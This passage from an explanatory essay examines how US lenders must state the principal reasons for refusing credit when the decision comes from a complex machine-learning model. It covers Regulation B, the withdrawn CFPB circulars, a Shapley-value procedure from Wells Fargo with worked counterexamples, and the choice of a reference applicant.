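A lender need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

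Some lenders decide in stages, for example by scoring an application and then passing borderline cases to an employee. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if both contributed. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. Those factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA.

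### Principal reasons compared with all the causes

These rules resemble the ideal of naming all and only the causes of a prediction, but they differ from it in both directions.

The phrase "only those factors actually scored" rules out features that the model does not use. A lender whose model ignores income could not give income as a reason, even if conditional Shapley values gave it a nonzero attribution. To be a reason for refusal, a factor must also have harmed the particular applicant. For example, payment history cannot be a principal reason for refusing someone who has never missed a payment, even if the lender scored it. This second condition excludes most irrelevant reasons.

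A notice must include every principal reason for the refusal, but it can omit a feature that moved the score only slightly. Regulation B does not define "principal" by a number or a formula, so it is hard to decide which reasons to list when many are about equally important. If six factors each added one point to a refused applicant's score, a notice with four reasons would omit two equally important ones. The lender could list all six, because the CFPB's remark about four reasons is advice about what helps applicants, not a limit.

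The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who passed at or slightly above the minimum score, or from all applicants. Suppose a traditional scorecard, on which more points are better, gives these results:

| | Payment history | Credit use |
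|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 20 |
| Average of applicants who narrowly passed | 25 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 40 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant falls short by 15 points on payment history and 10 on credit use. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls short by 10 points on payment history and 20 on credit use. The main reason for refusal is therefore payment history under the first method and credit use under the second, and the lender may use either. The law thus allows more than one explanation of the same refusal, as long as the one given is a true account of the scoring system.

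Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, which is not true of a model with interactions. The CFPB accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it is unclear what counts as substantially similar when neither original method applies to the model.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements to the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. In the 2022 circular, it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defense. In an endnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate models, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

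The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest reason on the list if it is not the real one. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. "Purchasing history" would probably not be good enough either if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop they used.

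These examples show that a reason can relate to the right feature and still be too vague. A faithful explanation might attribute most of a refusal to a feature the lender has labeled "purchasing history", but the customer would not learn which purchases mattered.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it gave general reasons that applied to the whole list. It wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It also did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. The CFPB identified no error in the two circulars and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

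The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statements about algorithms but did not change the law they interpreted. The act, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require specific, accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. A lender could now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is specific enough, or that it need not validate its explanation method in the way the endnote described. It would have more trouble arguing that it may give a reason its model did not use. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce the act, so a lender that violates it still faces legal risk despite the CFPB's withdrawal.

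A larger change to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The new rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ends the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because it harmed a protected group disproportionately. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It does not amend the notice duty in section 1002.9, and its new comments on special credit programs still refer to that duty.

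The rule nevertheless changes what an applicant can do with a truthful notice. If the lender refuses everyone from one zip code, and so refuses one ethnic group eight times as often as other applicants, an accurate notice would name the zip code. The disparity itself could have been the basis of a claim under the effects test, but the new rule applies ECOA to a neutral criterion only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. The notice would contain no evidence of that intention.

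The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued to challenge the rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. They object to the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B.

### The procedure from Wells Fargo

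The procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo is an attempt to choose principal reasons for models with interactions. The bank later applied for a patent on it, as Shanklin and colleagues note. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve.
2. Combine closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
3. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
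4. Give the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

Nair and colleagues work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, because models are often simpler on that scale. They reject LIME for this purpose because a linear model fitted near one applicant may be inaccurate for a reference applicant whose features are very different.

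They tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features modeled on credit bureau data. A neural network predicted the risk of default within 18 months, and the lender refused anyone whose risk exceeded 25 percent. The reference applicant had a risk of 1.6 percent.

One refused applicant had a risk of 85.8 percent. Without grouping, the four largest contributions were:

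| Feature | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days past due | 1.85 |
| Amount currently past due | 1.71 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 1.57 |
| Accounts 60 days past due | 0.98 |

Three of the four measures concern late payments, so a notice with two reasons would list late payment twice and omit the short credit history. When Nair and colleagues combined the three measures, late payment scored 4.48 and the short credit history 1.79, so the notice would list both.

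The separate contributions of the three late-payment measures add up to 4.55, but their contribution as a group is 4.48, and the contribution of credit age rises from 1.57 to 1.79. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so a lender cannot obtain it by adding up the output of ordinary SHAP software. They also warn that a group may not identify the reason to put in the notice. A contribution from "revolving credit" could come from heavy use of the credit available, a high balance or a low limit. Grouping avoids repetition but makes the reasons less specific, which was the concern of the 2023 circular.

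Another applicant was only just over the cutoff, with a risk of 29.4 percent. Credit age accounted for about 60 percent of the difference from the reference applicant, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year for 31 percent. These shares reasonably explain why the applicant scored so much worse than the reference, but they are a poor guide to what kept the applicant from being approved. In log-odds, the gap to the reference was 3.24, but the gap to the cutoff was only 0.22. The inquiries contributed 1.01 and interacted little with other features in the model, so without them the applicant would probably have been approved, even with the same short credit history.

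Nair and colleagues also ask lenders to restrict their models so that the explanations make sense. If more missed payments should mean more risk, the model's predicted risk should never fall as missed payments rise. In their simulation, the restricted network did slightly better on new data than an unrestricted one. They object to decision trees because applicants with nearly identical records can get different scores, and they see no way to justify this to the person refused.

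These are good reasons to build a different model, but they are not reasons to explain an existing one differently.

### A joint effect that hides both of its causes

Shanklin and colleagues tested whether the fourth step, choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, serves the purposes of the notice. In their counterexample, a short credit history and high utilization (use of most of the available credit) raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The applicant has all four problems, and the reference applicant has none.

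| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, so history and utilization get 2 each. A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilization would remove the whole joint effect, and so achieve more than correcting either of the listed factors.

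Suppose that scores are measured relative to the reference applicant's and that the lender refuses anyone above 6. The applicant scores 9.5. If the high utilization was a reporting error, correcting it would lower the score to 5.5 and reverse the refusal, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that entry. Correcting only the delinquency would leave the score at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 7, so neither would reverse the refusal.

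A notice that lists four reasons would name all four factors here. But if the applicant had two more independent problems worth 2.2 each, those would push history and utilization off the list.

A lender should not necessarily rank factors only by the effect of correcting each one alone. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, as under the OR rule, this method would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

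Ranking by separate effects can also mislead in the original example. It would produce a notice naming history and utilization, but an applicant who corrected both would gain no more than by correcting one. The best pair to correct together is delinquency and either history or utilization:

| Two reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of separate effects | Fall in score if both are corrected |
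|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and utilization | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| Delinquency and utilization | 5 | 7 | **7** |

Each criterion leads to a different notice (in the third row, history could replace utilization). Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which criterion should apply. They see a case for the Shapley ranking if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference in scores, but they find nothing in the regulation that requires this reading.

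The notice is meant to help applicants correct errors, which is a strong reason not to rely on the Shapley ranking alone. A lender can calculate each factor's separate effect by running the model once per factor. If changing one factor would have reversed the refusal, omitting it from the notice is hard to reconcile with the duty to disclose every principal reason, whatever its Shapley value.

The choice of criterion also affects comparisons between commercial products. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), FinRegLab, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested tools for generating adverse action reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that the study's criteria differed from the one implicit in the Wells Fargo procedure. A tool could do well on one of the three criteria above and badly on another without any error in its calculations.

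### Choosing the reference applicant

The reasons in the counterexample also depend on the reference applicant, whom Nair and colleagues let the lender choose.

| Problems the reference applicant has | Reference score | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilization, delinquency |
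| High utilization | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | History, delinquency |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | History, utilization |
| Short history, delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Utilization |

The lender would approve all five reference applicants, since none scores above 6. The first three have the same score, so the gap to explain is the same size for each, but the reasons still differ. Each row adds up correctly, but Sudjianto and Burakov observe that this shows only that the contributions account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

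Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an applicant who barely qualified shows the standard that the refused applicant missed. One of the CFPB's two example methods also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues permit this choice but used a much safer applicant in their illustration, which is why credit age counted for so much more than inquiries for the applicant just over the cutoff.

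In the table, the references closest to the cutoff point to history and utilization, which the original notice missed. This favors the proposal, but references equally close to the cutoff can give different reasons. The last row names only utilization, while a reference applicant with high utilization instead of a short history would also score 5.5 and would make history the only reason. If the lender averaged equally over these two references, history and utilization would get 2 each and the other factors nothing. The notice would then name both, although correcting one would be enough.

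Nair and colleagues also warn of two practical problems: the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and a different reference for each applicant could be hard to explain to customers. The CFPB's use of averages avoids basing the notice on one person who happened to be approved. A lender could do something similar by averaging over many narrowly approved applicants, provided it also checked whether correcting any single factor would have reversed the decision.

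### Whether applicants can act on the reasons

Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be true, but it doesn't require that the applicant be able to act on them. Nobody can quickly lengthen a credit history, and an applicant refused for "length of residence" may only be able to wait. But one purpose of the notice is to help people improve their credit, so it is natural to read each reason as advice.

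Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticized this reading in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They identified several assumptions behind treating an explanation as useful advice, whether it lists principal reasons or describes a change that would have reversed the decision.

One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world. Raising income might mean finding a better-paid job, but a new job would also shorten the applicant's time with their current employer. The lender may score that too, so the applicant's overall score could fall. In Beckers's savings example, by contrast, a raise improved another feature as well.

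Another assumption is that the data alone can put different features on a common scale. To find the approved record nearest to an applicant's, a lender must decide whether two fewer inquiries are a larger or smaller change than a ten-point fall in credit utilization. The lender can scale each change by how much that feature varies among customers, but the result may not reflect the effort each change would take. The same change may also be easy for one applicant and impossible for another with an identical record. Nair and colleagues partly recognize this by suggesting references that differ from the applicant only in features the applicant can change.

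Following advice that would improve a credit score may harm the applicant in other ways, such as by using up emergency savings to pay down a card. The advice may also stop working. Barocas and colleagues point out that such explanations assume that the model stays the same over time and that a change in the recommended direction always helps. A lender can ensure that such changes always help by restricting its model as Nair and colleagues propose. It cannot easily promise to keep the same model, since an applicant may need a year to build a better record and the lender may have replaced the model by then.

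A reason for refusing credit can be true even if the applicant could do nothing about it. For example, a short credit history may have been the main reason, and omitting it because the applicant could not change it would break the rule against leaving out principal reasons. Lenders that want to give advice should do so separately, after identifying the reasons.

Applicants who want to correct a mistake need to see every entry the model used, because any of them could be wrong. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct inaccuracies. The applicant in the counterexample could then find the misreported utilization even though the notice named only delinquency and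 inquiries.
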